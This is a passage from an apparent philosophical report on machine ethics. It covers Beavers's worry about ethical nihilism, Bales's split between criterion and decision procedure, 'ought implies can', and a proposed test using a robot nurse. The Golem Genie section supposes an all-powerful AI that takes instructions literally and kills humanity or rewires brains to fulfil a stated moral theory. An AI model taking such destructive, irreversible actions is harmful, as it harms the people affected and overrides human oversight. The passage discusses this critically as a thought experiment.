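The repair view assumes that when programmers change a theory to make it run, the result can be a better theory. Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, fears that the result may no longer be ethics, even if it keeps the name. He thinks the word "thinking" has already changed in this way, since many people now take it to mean a kind of computation. He calls his phone smart but doesn't take that to mean it is thoughtful, insightful or wise, qualities that the computational idea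 of thinking largely leaves out.

Beavers expects morality to change in the same way. Kant's ethics and utilitarianism are both hard to implement, so engineers turn to approaches that judge a machine by its behaviour, such as the moral Turing test. Under these approaches, an agent no longer needs a conscience to be moral. Once conscience and inner life are optional, being responsible for a harm comes to mean only having caused it. Beavers calls this outcome ethical nihilism, because it removes the guilt and accountability that traditional ethics relied on.

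Engineers probably couldn't bring this about just by using words in a new way. People can call a phone smart without forgetting what wisdom is. Fabio Fossa, who also contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, recommends keeping the two vocabularies apart. "Moral agent" can be a useful technical term for a machine that works within moral constraints, as long as nobody assumes the machine is the same kind of thing as a person.

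But Beavers has identified a real source of bias. If researchers keep only the theories they can program, their theories will become easier to program whether or not they become any better. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* argues for the theory that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, partly because other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise. That is a good reason for an engineer to choose the theory, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true. The paper's other argument, that rival systems are more likely to have intuitively bad consequences, is at least the right sort of evidence.

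According to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Anthony Beavers*, Beavers wants to use ideas from computing to "unearth insights buried in ethical theories" that people originally developed for humans.

### Can a theory be true if nobody can use it?

A utilitarian can admit that no machine could run the theory and still maintain that it is true. In 1971, R. Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. Critics had long complained that nobody has time to work out the consequences of every possible act. Bales replied that this is an objection to using utilitarianism as a decision procedure, not to utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness.

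Chess has a criterion of this sort. The best move is one that leads to the best result a player can get if both sides play perfectly from then on. This definition is correct even though nobody can use it to choose an opening move. The calculation is far too long, so players rely on maxims such as controlling the centre.

Utilitarianism fits this pattern because it is a form of consequentialism. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes consequentialism as, in part, the view that the value of an act's consequences can fully explain why it is right or wrong. Such an explanation can be correct even if nobody could have worked it out in time to act on it.

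If Bales is right, the results about how long moral calculation takes don't refute utilitarianism. But "whatever turns out best" gives little guidance to someone who asks what to do. Utilitarians usually add that we should follow whichever decision procedure has the best results. Finding the best procedure would take another impossible calculation, but people can compare a few. A hospital could try two rules for deciding which patients to see first, and count how many recover under each. Utilitarians therefore have good reason to care which procedures work in machines, even if no result could refute their criterion.

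This defence does not work for every theory. Kant expected people to test their maxims when deciding how to act, so his theory would have a serious problem if nobody could carry out the test.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do something they are unable to do. This principle does not necessarily refute a criterion that picks out acts nobody can identify, because being able to do something is different from being able to find out that one should do it. Suppose a man will die without the medicine in a locked safe, and a bystander doesn't know the combination. She can turn the dial to any number, so in one sense she can open the safe.

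In 1997, Frances Howard-Snyder argued that this sense of "can" is too weak. Some series of moves would beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, and an ordinary player is physically able to make each of them, but it would be silly to tell her she can beat him. A utilitarian can reply that opening the safe would still have been the best thing to do. That seems right, but then saying that the bystander "ought" to open it means only that it would be best if she did.

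In *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible”?*, Southwood separates several meanings of "ought", though he is concerned with a different obstacle. He calls something feasible if people can bring themselves to do it. One of his examples, from David Estlund, is a selfish man called Bill who dumps his rubbish by the road. Bill would easily succeed in disposing of it properly if he tried and didn't give up, but he can't bring himself to make the effort. Southwood also imagines a country, Pecunia, that could help its poor through progressive taxation, except that most of the middle class can't bring themselves to work hard enough for less money. It seems unworldly to say that the Pecunians ought to help their poor this way, but too lenient to say that they needn't.

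Southwood thinks both reactions are appropriate because they involve different oughts. The one we use in deciding what to do implies feasibility, but the one we use in holding people to account doesn't. So we can hold Bill to account even though he couldn't bring himself to behave better.

Unlike Bill, an agent that can't finish a calculation would fail however hard it tried, which makes its case harder for the utilitarian. Telling the bystander to dial the right combination doesn't help her decide what to do, and it would be unfair to blame her for not dialling it. The criterion still defines what would have been best, which is useful for judging results afterwards and for comparing procedures. Bales's defence therefore succeeds, but it preserves less than most people want from an ethical theory.

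Machines could also help us examine theories that people can't bring themselves to follow. Unlike Bill, a program that manages a household's money will give nearly all of it to strangers if its theory requires it. If the result appals us, we still have to work out whether the theory is too demanding or we are too selfish.

### Muehlhauser and Helm's genie

Some failures are easy to find without building anything. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that can reshape matter however it likes and takes its instructions literally. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it. The genie will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. If nobody supplies a set that covers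 every situation, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

They then consider what it, or a machine with similar powers, might do with particular theories.

- Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.
- Told to minimise human suffering, it would probably kill everyone painlessly.
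- Told to satisfy human desires as fully as possible, it might rewire people's brains so that all they want is to lie quietly on the ground. That would be easier than building a utopia, partly because one person's desires often conflict with another's.

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that nobody has yet identified a moral theory that would produce a universe we want if implemented everywhere.

Philosophers had already found several of these problems through thought experiments. In 1958, R. N. Smart objected to the theory that we should only minimise suffering by describing a ruler with a weapon that could painlessly destroy the human race. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give people any pleasures they liked while they floated in a tank. The genie adds great power and a literal reading of instructions. The power matters because a theory can seem harmless until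 someone is able to do the terrible thing it recommends. For example, minimising suffering seems harmless as a goal for a doctor, who will mostly prescribe painkillers and has no way to destroy the human race.

The examples aren't equally good evidence against the theories. In one version, the machine takes "pleasure" to mean any reward signal and builds tiny minds that maximize it. A utilitarian can say that the programmer defined pleasure badly. The example of the rewired brains is stronger evidence, because "satisfy people's desires" doesn't specify whether changing the desires is allowed. People face this question too, since parents can raise a child to want very little. Some utilitarians might accept that a universe of tiny contented minds would be best, and our distaste may not be reliable about something so remote from ordinary life.

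People are good at imagining the horrible outcomes of an ethical theory, but they often overlook a missing step in it because they already know what the theory is supposed to mean and fill in the step without noticing. Building a machine helps most with finding these missing steps. Nobody should build a machine powerful enough to carry out these theories just to see whether the outcomes are horrible.

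### A proposed test

To judge a particular failure, we can ask whether it would remain if a person followed the theory to the letter. The person may use ordinary abilities such as seeing, remembering and understanding speech, but may not add any moral opinion that isn't part of the theory. This test is the report's own proposal and doesn't come from any of these authors.

- If the failure would remain, the theory is incomplete or wrong.
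- If it would not, we should name the human capacity that made the difference and ask whether anyone could build it.

Suppose a robot nurse has to plan its afternoon by utilitarian calculation. It has ten patients, can visit any number of them in any order, and must find the plan that produces the most well-being. There are nearly ten million plans, and the robot must predict the effects of each, so it is still calculating when the afternoon ends. A human nurse who followed the theory to the letter would do worse, needing about 114 days even if she could assess one plan every second. Because the failure remains when a human replaces the robot, the theory is incomplete as a decision procedure and needs a rule for when to stop calculating. Following Bales, a utilitarian can accept this and still hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

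The robot may also fail because it has no way to compare one patient's back pain with another's loneliness. The human nurse would probably just decide which was worse. If there is a fact about which is worse, and a sympathetic person can estimate it, she has used a capacity that the robot lacks and that engineers can try to build. But if there is no such fact, she has added a moral opinion of her own. In that case there is no total well-being to maximise, so the utilitarian criterion itself doesn't determine what is right, and Bales's distinction can't help the utilitarian.

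In a third failure, the robot might skip a widow who says she is fine. A human nurse with the same theory would notice her unopened letters and yesterday's clothes, and put her first on the list. The robot would lack the nurse's ability to tell how someone is from small signs. Some of the models Kilov and colleagues tested matched ordinary people at a written version of this task, which is easier than noticing such signs in a real kitchen. Defenders of the limit view who think only someone who has been lonely can recognise loneliness would need to show that machines keep missing these signs.

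The test can't settle every case. Suppose one patient is dying and will hardly notice whether anyone comes, so the robot spends the time cheering up someone livelier. A person who strictly followed utilitarianism would do the same, so the machine isn't at fault. Many people would conclude that the theory is wrong, while a utilitarian might say that the robot made the right choice, and the test can't show which of them is right.

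It is also hard to imagine a person who adds nothing to a theory, because we can't easily set our own moral sense aside. A simple program like Jeremy has no moral sense, which makes it more useful here than a language model. If someone asks a language model to plan the afternoon as a utilitarian would, it will probably fill the gaps in the theory with what it has learned from human writing, just as the nurse fills them from experience, and nobody will notice the gaps.
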